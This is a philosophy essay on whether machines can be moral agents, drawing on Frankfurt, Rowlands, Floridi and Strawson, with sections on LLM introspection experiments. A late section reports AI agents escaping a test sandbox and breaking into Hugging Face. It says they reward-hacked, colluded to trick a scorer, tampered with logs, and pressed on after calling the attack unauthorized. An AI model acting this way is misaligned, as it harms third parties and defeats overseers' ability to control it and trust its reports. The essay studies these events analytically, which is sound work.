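Véliz's argument is stronger when it concerns caring. She follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. On this view, the zombie may know that the woman's foot hurts, but that knowledge alone won't make it move. Semler says that the zombie may also want other people to be well, and that a desire needn't involve any feeling. A teacher who wants a pen to write on the board usually feels nothing in particular about the pen. But she wants the pen only as a means, and someone who sides with Véliz will say that her purposes must eventually lead to something that matters to her. Semler thinks that this could be an unfelt desire too, such as the desire to share what she knows. The disagreement is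 then about whether anything can matter to a being that feels nothing, and neither side has a case that settles it.

Both sides can explain psychopaths, so the case doesn't decide between them. Véliz points out that psychopaths may be highly intelligent and able to report what other people consider wrong, yet feel no guilt or sympathy. She agrees with those who say that they aren't full moral agents. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who are simply bad, or that their failings may come from other defects, in their ability to govern themselves. Psychopaths are also conscious, so they can't show us what a being without consciousness would be like. Semler admits that nothing now has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that something could is partly speculative.

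The pump has no feelings, but it also fails every test Semler would set. If we take "reasoning" in premise 3 to mean being responsive to moral reasons and having some understanding of them, the premise excludes the pump but not Huck. Huck could probably explain why it is cruel to betray a friend, even if he has never thought of applying the explanation to Jim. The premise might also exclude an advanced machine that felt nothing, depending on how much understanding is possible without feeling.

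Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that a machine could respond to moral reasons without being conscious, but objects that most of the machines people might build would rely on moral deference, which means taking their moral views from someone else. The bridge program defers to its judge, and Goodall's network would defer to the people who scored the crashes. Suppose a woman never lies, but only because her sister, who has excellent judgement, has told her that lying is wrong. If her sister changed her mind, the woman would start lying. Most of us began by deferring to our parents in this way, but a child who comes to see what a rule is for can also see when it is unfair and will eventually say so, whereas the bridge program has no way to object when its judge is wrong.

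## Self-evaluation: whether judging one's own motives makes an agent moral

A child who realizes that one of her parents' rules is unfair may regret enforcing it on her little brother. She is judging herself, and many philosophers have thought that an agent that can't do this isn't moral at all. Premise 3 of the objection to mindless morality reflects this view by requiring self-evaluation as well as reasoning. An agent may have one without the other. Kant's shopkeeper reasons well about his profits, but he may never ask himself whether he cares too much about money.

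### Frankfurt's wanton

In *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a creature that never asks such questions a wanton. In Frankfurt's terms, a man who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If he also wishes he didn't want one, he has a second-order desire, which is a desire about his desires. If he wants a particular desire to move him to act, he has a second-order volition. A wanton has no second-order volitions. He acts on his desires without caring which of them moves him.

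Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving, but it is too strong for him. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, perhaps because he needs the money for food, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls such preferences second-order volitions. He thinks that only the unwilling addict is a person, and he classes very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons. The lecture notes *frankfurt ii* object that this seems a bit stipulative, since we would surely still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. That is a fair objection to Frankfurt's use of the word "person", but the addicts still differ in whether they care which desire they act on.

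Frankfurt's wanton can deliberate about how to get what he wants, so he could plan a burglary in detail without asking whether he should want the jewels. Caring about one's own desires doesn't make a person good, and Frankfurt says that second-order volitions don't have to express a moral stance. A hired killer who feels sorry for a victim may be ashamed of his softness and train himself out of it. He has then judged his motives by a standard and revised them, but this has made him a worse man. Huck Finn also judged himself after he lied to protect Jim, and he mistakenly concluded that he had done wrong.

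So self-evaluation isn't sufficient to make an agent good. Those who consider it essential claim instead that an agent's motives can't be morally good or bad unless the agent can examine them.

### Why reflection seems essential

Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary follower of Kant, gives one reason for this claim in a passage that Rowlands (2012) quotes and disputes in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*. Korsgaard says that an animal acting on instinct is aware of the thing it fears or wants. A rational animal is also aware that she fears or wants it, and that she is inclined to act as a result, so she can ask whether she should. When a mother whose son has just broken a vase feels her hand go up, she can notice that she wants to hit him. Once she notices, her desire no longer determines what she will do, and she needs a reason.

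Korsgaard thinks that obligation comes from this need. If the mother endorses the impulse on reflection, she has a reason to act on it, and if she rejects it, she is obliged to hold back. An animal that never steps back from its impulses never asks whether to act on them, so it has no obligations. For Korsgaard, the essence of morality is judging what we ought to do and acting on that judgement, not altruism.

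Rowlands finds a similar requirement in Aristotle, who thought that a virtuous person must know that what she is doing is virtuous and choose it for that reason. Rowlands calls this the reflection condition, and he thinks its appeal comes from an idea about control. He imagines a man named Smith who has no access to his own motives. Smith steps back from an oncoming bus without knowing what made him do it. He can neither resist his motives nor embrace them. Someone ought to do something only if he can, so it makes no sense to say that Smith ought to resist his motives. They move him, but they have no authority over him. If moral motives must have such authority, then Smith has no moral motives, and neither does any animal that can't reflect.

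### Rowlands's moral subjects

An elephant called Eleanor, the matriarch of her family, was dying and could no longer stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, helped her to her feet and gently pushed her to make her walk. Eleanor fell again. Grace cried out, tried to lift her and failed, then stayed beside her for an hour as night fell.

If Grace were human, we would say without hesitation that she felt compassion. Rowlands leaves the question of what she felt to scientists and argues only that nothing in the concept of morality prevents her from having acted out of moral concern. She could be what he calls a moral subject, a being that moral considerations sometimes move to act. He doesn't call her a moral agent, because moral agents are responsible for what they do. Courts used to try and execute animals for crimes, and he assumes that few people want to bring that back. Pierce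 (2013), reviewing *Can Animals Be Moral?*, where Rowlands sets out his theory, quotes his view that all moral agents are moral subjects but a moral subject need not be a moral agent.

Philosophers have usually treated what moves someone and how we may evaluate him as the same question, but Rowlands points out that they are different. He imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him, so that whenever she says "Rosebud" he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire moves him, but he deserves no credit for the clean floor.

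Rowlands uses emotions to explain how a creature without moral concepts can have a moral motive. A man may be indignant because his colleague snubbed him. If she didn't, his indignation rests on a factual mistake. If she did, but he deserved it because he had been unbearable the last time they met, Rowlands calls the indignation misguided. An emotion is "morally laden" if it is misguided unless some moral claim is true. Here the claim is that she was wrong to snub him. Similarly, Grace's distress might be misguided unless Eleanor's suffering is bad. According to Rowlands, Grace needn't be able to think that the suffering is bad, as long as her emotion tracks the fact that it is.

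Rowlands then challenges the reflection condition with a character he calls Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Other people's suffering saddens Myshkin, so he relieves it. Their happiness delights him, so he helps them get what they want if doing so will hurt no one. But he can't ask whether his feelings are the right ones or whether he ought to act on them.

Someone who accepts the reflection condition will say that Myshkin's motives only look moral. Rowlands replies by adding a second man, Marlow, who can examine motives expertly and who concludes, case by case, that what Myshkin feels and does is right. There are then good reasons for Myshkin's kindness, even if he can't grasp them. It could still be objected that Myshkin is right only by accident, so Rowlands supposes that unconscious processes in Myshkin's mind reliably pick out what matters in each situation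 and produce the right feeling. Myshkin now has moral reasons and differs from Marlow only in being unaware of them. Rowlands thinks it would be unreasonable to deny that Myshkin is a moral subject.

He supports this with a comparison to blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess where an object is, they do better than chance. Rowlands imagines someone with no visual experience whose hunches are so good that he can catch a baseball. The hunches come from his eyes and the visual part of his brain. It seems more natural to say that this person sees in an unusual way than that he doesn't see. Similarly, Rowlands thinks Myshkin is moral in an unusual way.

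### The "miracle of the meta"

Korsgaard's defenders can still object that Myshkin has no control over the processes that produce his feelings. Marlow can step back from his motives and decide which to act on, and they may think this ability gives his motives their moral standing.

Rowlands answers that Marlow's judgement about his motives is one more state of mind, and that we can ask what controls it. If Marlow were a guard in a brutal prison, he might feel an urge to humiliate a prisoner and ask himself whether he should. The uniform and the other guards' laughter might affect his answer without his noticing, so that he decides the prisoner deserves it. He would then be at the mercy of his judgements, as Myshkin is at the mercy of his feelings. Rowlands takes this worry from psychologists who think that behaviour depends more on people's situations than on their characters, but his main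 point would hold even if they were wrong. If an unexamined motive can control someone, so can an unexamined judgement of that motive, or a judgement of that judgement. In the book, he calls the belief that control appears when we move up a level the "miracle-of-the-meta".

The argument works against anyone who thinks that reflection frees us from all influences. But a mother doesn't need that kind of freedom to control her temper. Her judgement that she mustn't hit her son can stop her hand, even though something caused the judgement too. Her reflection succeeds if that judgement depends on the right things, such as the fact that he is four and broke the vase by accident. The guard's reflection failed because his judgement depends on the wrong things, but his failure doesn't show that reflection never works.

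Rowlands could reply that the argument now depends entirely on reliability, and that Myshkin's unconscious processes are reliable too. But they are reliable only because Rowlands stipulates it. A real Myshkin would probably have blind spots. If he felt nothing for people who spoke a foreign language, he couldn't discover this fault by examining himself, as Marlow might.

The argument also gives Rowlands too little support for the claim that reflection isn't necessary. He argues directly that reflection isn't sufficient to make a motive moral, and infers that it probably isn't necessary either. But a ticket isn't sufficient to get someone to Paris, since the train may break down, and she may still need one. Rowlands would answer that reflection, unlike a ticket, is the wrong kind of thing to produce the result, but that is true only if reflection is supposed to provide complete control.

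Reflection might matter even when it doesn't give an agent control over his motives. Frankfurt's unwilling addict can't control his craving, but unlike the wanton addict, he counts giving in as a failure. So someone can hold himself to a standard he lacks the strength to meet, and the miracle-of-the-meta argument doesn't show that this is unimportant. Korsgaard's claim is partly about holding oneself to a standard, since she says that the mother must question her impulse, not merely be able to suppress it.

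This defence has a regress of its own. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving is another desire, and we may ask why it should count as his standard any more than the craving does. It isn't enough that the wish is about the craving. A better answer is that he can give reasons for the wish, such as what the drug is doing to his children, and would be troubled if someone showed him those reasons were bad.

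Rowlands has therefore refuted the defence of the reflection condition that rests on control, but another defence remains. His example is still persuasive about kindness, since most of us would call Myshkin kind even after learning that he never examined his motives. Duty is a harder case. If Myshkin promised to visit a dull aunt and then met a crying child on the way, his feelings would keep him with the child. That might be the right choice once, but if it happened every Sunday, a man who could reflect would start to worry that he was neglecting his aunt.

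### If animals act for moral reasons, why don't we blame them?

Delon (2024) argues in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that it is hard to hold, as Rowlands does, that animals can act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do. On Quality of Will, a prominent theory of responsibility, a person is responsible for an action when it expresses goodwill, ill will or a lack of concern. Goodwill here means caring about the things that make an action right, whether or not one thinks of them as making it right. This is why some philosophers give Huck credit for protecting Jim. If Grace is as Rowlands describes her, she cares about Eleanor's suffering in the same way, so she seems to deserve credit too, and an orca that torments a baby seal might deserve blame.

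Delon presents this as a dilemma. If Rowlands accepts that some animals are morally responsible, he no longer needs a separate category of moral subjects. If he denies it, he must admit that acting for moral reasons means less in an elephant than in us. Nomy Arpaly, whose account of moral worth Delon uses, avoids the dilemma by denying that a dog can respond to moral reasons at all, because it can't grasp things like friendship or respect for persons.

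In defence of his distinction, Rowlands discusses two ten-year-old English boys who abducted, tortured and murdered a small child in 1993. He thinks they were too young to be responsible but that their motives were evil. Delon points out that a court convicted them. He adds that we judge children's motives partly to bring them up as responsible adults, a purpose that doesn't extend to animals. The second point explains why we judge children's motives, but it doesn't show that Rowlands is wrong. We would think the boys' motives were evil even if we had no hope of educating them.

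Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, suggests a better reason for not holding animals responsible. People often act out of habit, without conscious reasoning, and may then be much like other animals. We still hold people responsible because they can intervene deliberately. A man who parks across his neighbour's gate out of habit can see the problem when she complains and decide to stop. Musschenga thinks that animals can interrupt their habits, but not deliberately.

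This reintroduces control as a condition of responsibility rather than of moral motivation. A strict believer in Quality of Will won't accept it, since on that theory Grace's concern is enough for responsibility. But it explains why we might excuse Grace and blame the man without denying that both have motives we can judge.

Rowlands distinguishes moral agents by how well they understand what they are doing, its likely consequences and how to evaluate them, which he allows is a matter of degree. Wisnewski (2014), reviewing *Can Animals be Moral?*, suggests that such understanding may make moral progress possible, which would give reflection a purpose even if it doesn't provide control. But Wisnewski doubts that understanding explains responsibility, because if I wasn't responsible for something when I did it, it is unclear how understanding that I caused it could make me responsible.

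Delon became more sympathetic to animal responsibility while writing. He suggests that an animal's conduct may reflect well or badly on it, so we can call a dog courageous even if it would be wrong to hold the dog accountable. On this view, we can call Myshkin, and perhaps Grace, kind although neither can judge itself by a norm, so Premise 3 is too strong. Its defenders could instead require that an agent either care about what matters morally or be able to judge its own conduct by moral norms. That requirement would still exclude the infusion pump, which does neither.

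### A machine without concern or reflection

Supporters of mindless morality might hope that the pump is at least a moral subject. According to Rowlands, something is a moral subject if it is sensitive to what makes a situation good or bad, we can assess that sensitivity as right or wrong, and a reliable mechanism produces it. The pump's sensor detects that a patient's breathing is slowing, which is bad. The pharmacists approve of how the pump responds, and it nearly always responds in the same way. But if that is enough, a smoke alarm is also a moral subject, because it detects something bad and reliably responds in a way we approve of.

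Rowlands can exclude them both, because he says that moral subjects take in the good and bad features of a situation through their emotions. Grace is distressed when Eleanor falls, but the pump feels no distress. Without emotions, saying that moral considerations move the pump means only that its behaviour varies with the patient's condition. So the category of moral subjects offers Floridi little help, because it includes beings that can't reflect only if they are concerned about something. A machine might qualify if it could have the unfelt desire for other people's good that Semler describes, but the pump has no such desire.

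We could also imagine a machine that reflects but has no feelings. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems can't truly reflect on themselves. They hold that a fully autonomous agent sets its own goals, chooses from a decent range of options, and can examine and revise the values that guide its choices. Current systems adjust to feedback but, in their view, can't revise their basic values. A language model may write that it respects itself, but they deny it has the self-understanding that self-respect requires.

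Formosa and colleagues compare such systems to people with oppressive upbringings. A woman whose family taught her from childhood that women should obey their husbands may examine that belief and sincerely endorse it. Some philosophers think her endorsement doesn't make the belief fully her own, because the same upbringing shaped the way she examines it. The comparison supports Rowlands's suspicion of higher-level judgements, but it also counts against that suspicion, because nobody chooses their first values. We hope the woman will one day be able to question what her family taught her, and experiments could partly settle whether a machine could do the same.

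The same paper allows for a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. Its example is a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has deliberated about its duty to warn people, not just because someone designed it to. One such decision wouldn't be enough, but a system might count as a limited moral agent if it could identify moral considerations, weigh competing principles and decide well in a rich variety of new cases. Formosa and colleagues think the most promising way to build such a system is to combine learning from examples with explicit ethical principles, though they admit that the result might only appear to deliberate.

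The system as described need not examine its own motives, so it is mostly a case of reasoning without self-evaluation. They add that, if it weren't conscious, it might be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Grace, by contrast, is a moral patient and perhaps a moral subject, but not a moral agent.

### What language models can report about themselves

An agent must have some access to its own motives to judge them. It is hard to find out whether a language model has such access by asking it, because it has learnt from writing in which people describe their inner lives and could describe its own state convincingly without detecting anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore put something into models that their reports could be checked against.

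As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and add it while the model is processing something else. Lindsey told the models that someone might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether they noticed one. Control trials had no injection. In one trial with an injection, Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, immediately said that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, then connected it with capital letters. Lindsey warns that some details, such as its remark that the thought was "overly intense", may have been embellishments.

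The strongest model detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20 per cent of Lindsey's trials. False alarms matter too, because a model that always answered yes would never miss an injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, told models that half the trials would be controls. The models detected injections at moderate rates and gave no false alarms. They did best in their usual role as assistants, which suggests that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant brings out most of the ability.

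We could believe such a model when it reported that something was influencing it, but its silence would be only weak evidence that nothing was. Suppose we run 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and the model notices 20 of the injections and raises no false alarms. Every report it makes is correct. But it reports nothing in the other 180 trials, and 80 of those, or 44 per cent, included an injection.

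Even a correct self-report may contain little information. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models and found that the models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. A manager with the same limitation might sense that something other than the evidence had influenced his decision to sack an employee, but not know whether it was dislike, envy or feeling unwell. He would have a reason to check his decision, but not enough information to judge his motive.

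These experiments test whether a model can report a state, which is different from judging that state by a norm. A woman may notice that she envies her sister and say so calmly. She evaluates herself only if she also thinks she shouldn't envy her, perhaps because her sister has worked hard and done her no harm. In Lindsey's example, there was nothing wrong with thinking about capital letters, so the model had nothing to disapprove of.

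Language models can already correct their own drafts by comparing them with written principles. This is a kind of self-evaluation, but the model can do it by reading the draft as it would read someone else's, which requires no knowledge of why it wrote what it did. The principles may also remain norms external to the model.

A more demanding experiment could combine the two abilities. Researchers might inject a bias against foreigners into a model and ask it whether the last hospital bed should go to a foreign patient or to a local one who is less seriously ill. A model that noticed the bias would be reporting a state. If it also recognised that nationality was no reason to refuse someone a bed, it would be judging that state by a norm. If it then gave the bed to the sicker patient, it would be revising its decision accordingly.

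## Responsibility, accountability and blame

Suppose a language model assigns the last hospital bed to the wrong patient because of a bias it did not detect. The family of the patient who should have had the bed will want to know who is to blame, and "the model" won't satisfy them as an answer. Floridi grants that blaming a program would be ridiculous, just as it would be to scold a phone app, and he calls the objection about responsibility "the only one with real strength".

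### Sources that nobody can blame

According to this objection, something is a moral agent only if we could in principle put it on trial. Floridi distinguishes cases where holding an agent responsible would be unfair from cases where it would make no sense. It would be unfair to blame a nurse for an overdose if the manufacturer had misprinted the label, but it would make no sense to blame the syringe. The objection is that blaming an artificial agent would make no sense either.

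Floridi replies by separating accountability from responsibility. In his usage, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is therefore accountable for the deaths if it meets his criteria for an agent, but to blame only if it also has a mental life. He thinks his critics wrongly assume that every discussion of what ought to be done is about who is responsible.

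He offers three counterexamples. Good parents evaluate what small children do before the children are responsible for it. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, although to the dogs it is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and never meant to marry his mother, so he was the source of these evils without being to blame for them.

None of these cases is much like the infusion pump. Parents tell a three-year-old that it was unkind to bite her brother partly because they expect her to understand why one day, which nobody expects of the pump. A dog that digs a skier out of the snow is a source of his rescue, but so is the helicopter that flies him to hospital. If the dog cared about the skier, it might be one of Rowlands's moral subjects, but Floridi's example doesn't require that. Oedipus could reason about what he had done, and he judged himself so harshly that he put out his own eyes.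 His story is tragic largely because he held himself to a norm he had unknowingly broken.

Floridi also uses "accountable" without its ordinary implication that the accountable party owes someone an answer. If coins fall through a hole in a club's cash box, the hole is the source of the loss, but the treasurer is accountable in the ordinary sense because she owes the members an explanation. Similarly, when a dog bites a postman, the dog is the source of the injury and its owner has to answer for it. In Floridi's usage, the dog is accountable. He is free to define the word as he likes, but people who hear that a machine is accountable may suppose that someone can call it to account, and he doesn't mean that.

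Floridi says that if we can't blame a machine that causes evil, we can still re-engineer it so that it stops. This wouldn't punish the machine, just as building higher banks to prevent a flood doesn't punish the river. He also lists forms of censure that match those we use on people: monitoring and modifying the machine, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without keeping a copy. Antivirus programs already offer their users a similar choice.

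The comparison with the river is good, but accepting it means conceding a large part of the objection. People raise the banks because the river is dangerous. If the hospital should treat an evil pump exactly as it would a dangerous one, its engineers learn nothing from "evil" that they wouldn't learn from "dangerous". Floridi can still say that the pump caused the harm and that the harm was evil, but his critics never denied either claim. They denied that the harm gives us grounds to judge the pump as we judge the murderous nurse, and he seems to agree.

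Floridi comes close to saying so when he disputes the philosopher John Kekes's view that evil actions always reflect badly on whoever performs them. If a drone escapes human control and kills a family that it has mistaken for terrorists, Floridi thinks it has done something evil but is not responsible for it. He also says that an agent is evil, in a derivative sense, if it regularly causes evil. So a drone could be evil even if none of its actions reflected badly on it.

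### What blame adds to prevention

Floridi thinks we praise and blame people largely to influence how they behave. If blame had no other purpose, re-engineering could serve the same purpose for machines. The philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives a different account of blame. If a man treads on a woman's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help her or did it out of contempt. But she will resent the contempt far more than the slip, because resentment is a response to the attitude someone's action shows towards us.

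Strawson contrasted feelings such as resentment and gratitude with the "objective attitude", in which we regard someone as a thing to be managed, treated or trained. Suppose a man keeps arriving late for work. His manager may tell him that he is letting the others down, expect an apology, and think less of him if he shrugs. Or she may take the objective attitude and quietly put him on later shifts. The new shifts may solve the problem better than a reproach would, but if he learnt that she no longer expected anything of him, he might well feel insulted.

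Strawson thought we could take the objective attitude towards anyone for a time, perhaps as a rest from the strain of dealing with them. He also distinguished two kinds of plea, which roughly match Floridi's distinction between what is unfair and what makes no sense. "She didn't know the label was wrong" is a reason not to resent what the nurse did, though we may still resent other things she does. "He's only two" is a reason not to regard the child as someone to resent at all. A plea for the pump would be of the second kind, although the child, unlike the pump, will grow up.

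Blame can also matter when there is nothing left to prevent. Suppose the murderous nurse dies the day after her patient. She can't hurt anyone else, and no punishment could improve her, but the patient's daughter still blames her and is right to. If the pump had killed the patient by accident and the hospital had scrapped it the next morning, the daughter might hate the sight of similar pumps, but she wouldn't think that this one should have cared more about her mother. From the nurse she would have wanted an admission of what she had done and some remorse. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, report a related argument that blaming wrongdoers loses its meaning if they can't respond with feelings such as shame. (Himma's point about pride and shame is similar.)

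None of this makes blame better than prevention. A hospital that reproached the nurse and left the drug cupboard unlocked would be failing its patients. But if prevention is all we can sensibly want from a machine, we are treating it as something to manage rather than blame.

### Does naming the machine excuse its makers?

Floridi thinks one advantage of his theory is that we no longer have to look for a responsible individual every time something evil happens. He points out that teams write software, often using parts that other people made, and that programs may affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In 2008, Google News picked up a 2002 article about United Airlines' risk of bankruptcy and presented it as current because it had no date. Other services repeated the story, automated trading programs reacted, and the airline's shares fell from $12 to $3, although they recovered most of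 the loss by the end of the day. Several people had probably been a little careless, but it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame for a fall of that size.

Some people will worry that a hospital whose pump has killed a patient could use Floridi and Sanders's view to end the search for a culprit at the pump. Behdadi and Munthe say that the view creates a "responsibility gap", in which the machine has done wrong but we can't blame it, and we may be unable to blame its makers either, because they couldn't predict what it would do.

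Defenders of the view can reply that identifying the source of a harm doesn't excuse anyone. If a polluted well makes a village ill, the well is the source of the illness, but the council that never tested the water is still to blame. Floridi himself says that the more powerful our artificial agents become, the greater our duty to exercise care, foresight and restraint, and that perhaps we should never build some of them.

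That reply is correct, but another of Floridi's comparisons weakens it. He treats a gun as an extension of the people who use it, so they are responsible for what it does. For machines that behave independently of human intervention, he prefers a comparison with parents and children. Parents may be partly to blame for what their child does, but at some point, as with the serial killer in his thirties, the grown-up son is to blame instead.

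The parents' share of the blame shrinks because their son can now answer for himself. The pump, as Floridi agrees, never becomes able to do so. If its makers' share shrank as it became more independent, nobody would bear the rest of the blame. Floridi's other comparison, of artificial agents to pets, is better. Pets can do a great deal of harm without being responsible for any of it. When a dog bites someone, we hold the owner responsible, and we expect more care from her if she knew the dog was unpredictable.

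Sometimes no one is to blame, because the makers took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen the fault. The death is then an accident. But the hospital can learn this only by investigating what people did, so it can't use the pump's role as a reason to stop investigating.

Some writers whom Behdadi and Munthe discuss would divide responsibility for a machine's actions among its designers, users and investors, and some would require someone to agree to take it on. Behdadi and Munthe object that no one is responsible if nobody agrees, and that if a moral agent deserves blame for what it did, no one else can remove that blame by volunteering for it. The second objection does not apply to the pump, because the pump deserves no blame. The hospital can decide who will answer for the pump before anyone connects it to a patient.

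### Two ways round the dispute

Some philosophers want to set aside the question of what goes on inside a machine because it is hard to answer. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) suggests that we ask how artificial agents appear to us. Like Floridi, he points out that we can't inspect other people's minds. When we hold people responsible, even in court, we go by what they do and how they seem. He compares this with the theatre, where a good actor appears to have his character's feelings and nobody asks whether he has them.

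Coeckelbergh thinks we should hold a robot "virtually" responsible if it appears to have the capacities we expect of a responsible person, whether or not it really has them. We could then also blame it virtually, which would require only that it appear unhappy when we do. He thought no robot of the time appeared to be a moral agent, and that until one did, people should blame the users and designers.

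Coeckelbergh is right that we have to rely on appearances, but we usually treat them as evidence of what lies behind them. A widow who lends her savings to a charming swindler has only his appearance to go by, and she is still wrong about him. Coeckelbergh accepts that some ways of seeing an agent are more adequate than others. But he also wants to remain agnostic about what goes on inside it, so he can't say the more adequate ways are closer to the truth about its mind.

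The makers of a machine also choose how it appears. A manufacturer could cheaply add a loudspeaker to a pump so that it apologised in a trembling voice after every overdose. Few people would be fooled by that pump, but a more convincing one might fool them. Coeckelbergh explains when we may treat a machine as though it were to blame, but he leaves open whether it really is, which is what the objection is about.

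Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers have used so many concepts of moral agency that they are often not discussing the same thing. They therefore propose asking how far artificial entities should take part in practices such as assigning responsibility, instead of asking what a moral agent is. They mention Sven Nyholm's suggestion that machines working with people might share responsibility with them. To decide how far a machine should take part, they would consider how valuable its task is, what harm it might do, and how including it would affect the way people deal with one another.

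For a hospital writing a policy on its pumps, asking how far machines should be included in practices of responsibility is more useful than asking whether the pumps meet a definition of moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe admit that this question has its own difficulties. A rule strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude some human beings who ought to be included, and loosening it to include them all may let in some machines.

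They also recommend that, when we are unsure, we risk treating some things as moral agents that aren't rather than excluding some that are. That makes sense if the danger is that we might ignore a being that deserves to be taken seriously. It makes less sense for blame, because people who have already blamed a machine may look less hard for the manager who ignored its alarms.

Behdadi and Munthe's approach soon returns to the old question. To decide whether we should blame a pump, we have to ask what blame is meant to do and whether the pump can play its part. Strawson would answer that the pump must be able to understand the complaint and see its own conduct in the light of it. Reasoning and self-evaluation then matter again, as reasons for including a machine in the practice of blame or leaving it out. So they change the question too, but the objection can help to answer the new one.

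### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves in an environment that was supposed to be closed. They got out of it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do so.

Early accounts did not portray the agents as malicious. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied any malicious intent and said the models were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune concluded that the AI hadn't known it was hacking.

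OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes that conclusion hard to accept. It quotes the written reasoning of an agent that wrote that it was attacking another company, called this "arguably unauthorized", and continued because of its goal. OpenAI explains much of the behaviour as reward hacking, in which agents get a high score by means that nobody intended. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, 93 per cent were among those 198.

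Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), agents worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting these answers, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that its scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

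Saying that the agents meant no harm sounds like an excuse, and people make excuses only for those they might otherwise blame. They don't make excuses for a river after a flood. The excuse is also fairly weak, because someone can do wrong without ill will, as when a student who likes the examiner breaks into the examiner's office to copy the answers. The technical report by OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", which presumably means that the company didn't intend them, since the agents planned their actions in some detail.

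The agents also behaved differently. One noted that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one of them wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical. We won't." The pump can't make or act on judgements like these. What an agent wrote may not have determined what it did, as with the manager's page of pros and cons, but the agents that refused did act as they had written.

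Such agents look much more like moral agents by Coeckelbergh's test than the robots of 2009 did, and some people treated them that way. One reader who commented on the *Brief independent investigation* asked for the name of an agent that had refused, so that people could honour it as virtuous.

OpenAI's response was mostly management in Strawson's sense. OpenAI reports that it quarantined the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does) of the model most involved. It strengthened the barriers around its tests and extended its monitoring of what agents write as they reason. It also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to stay within their permissions.

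These measures closely match the forms of censure that Floridi proposed. He also asked whether censure should apply to a single offender or to everything of the same type. OpenAI quarantined the whole model, so if any of the agents that refused were running on it, they were quarantined too. This is a sensible precaution, but as a punishment it would be unjust to those agents, because it would penalize them for what others of the same type did.

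The training is less like raising a river bank, because it changes what the models tend to do as well as what they can do. Parents also use rewards to change how their children behave, but they hope the children will eventually see the reasons for themselves. Rewarding a model for stopping safely doesn't by itself show that the model will ever see the reasons for stopping.

The demands for an explanation went to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the tests in late June, but those on call advised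 that there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) says that three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Another reader of the *Brief independent investigation* criticised the company for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

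In this case, people named the agents as the source of the break-in, or in Floridi's terms, as accountable for it. But the agents' maker, OpenAI, still had to explain why it hadn't acted on what its own staff saw in May.

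## What "good" and "evil" can mean when said of a machine

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into the traditional division between natural and moral evil. It wasn't natural evil, because people built the agents that did it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it, so it was moral evil only if somebody there was negligent. In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders proposed a third category for such events, artificial evil.

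Floridi and Sanders's own examples are more ordinary. A patient dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. A monitor restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with another program, and the patient is at greater risk until it is working again. People call such events "bad luck" or "technical incidents", terms that Floridi and Sanders regard as admissions of ignorance.

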